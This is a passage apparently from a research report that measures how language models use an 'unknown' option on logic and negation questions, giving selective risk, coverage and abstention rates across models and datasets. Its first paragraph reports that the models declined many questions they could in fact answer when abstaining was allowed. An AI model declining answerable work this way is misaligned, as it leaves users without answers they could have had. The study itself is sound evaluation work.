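The experimenters then removed the "unknown" option and repeated the questions that the models had declined. The models got about 66% of them right, compared with 50% for guessing. The models had therefore declined many questions they could answer because the option was available.

The option to decline still lowered the error rate on the questions the models answered. They got about 91% of these right, so the selective risk was about 9% at a coverage of 65%, compared with 21% when they had to answer everything. But how often they declined varied widely, from 15% of questions for Gemini on FOLIO to 69% for GPT-5.4-nano on a synthetic set. Adding the option to a negation check can therefore change how many pairs get a verdict, as well as which pairs fail.
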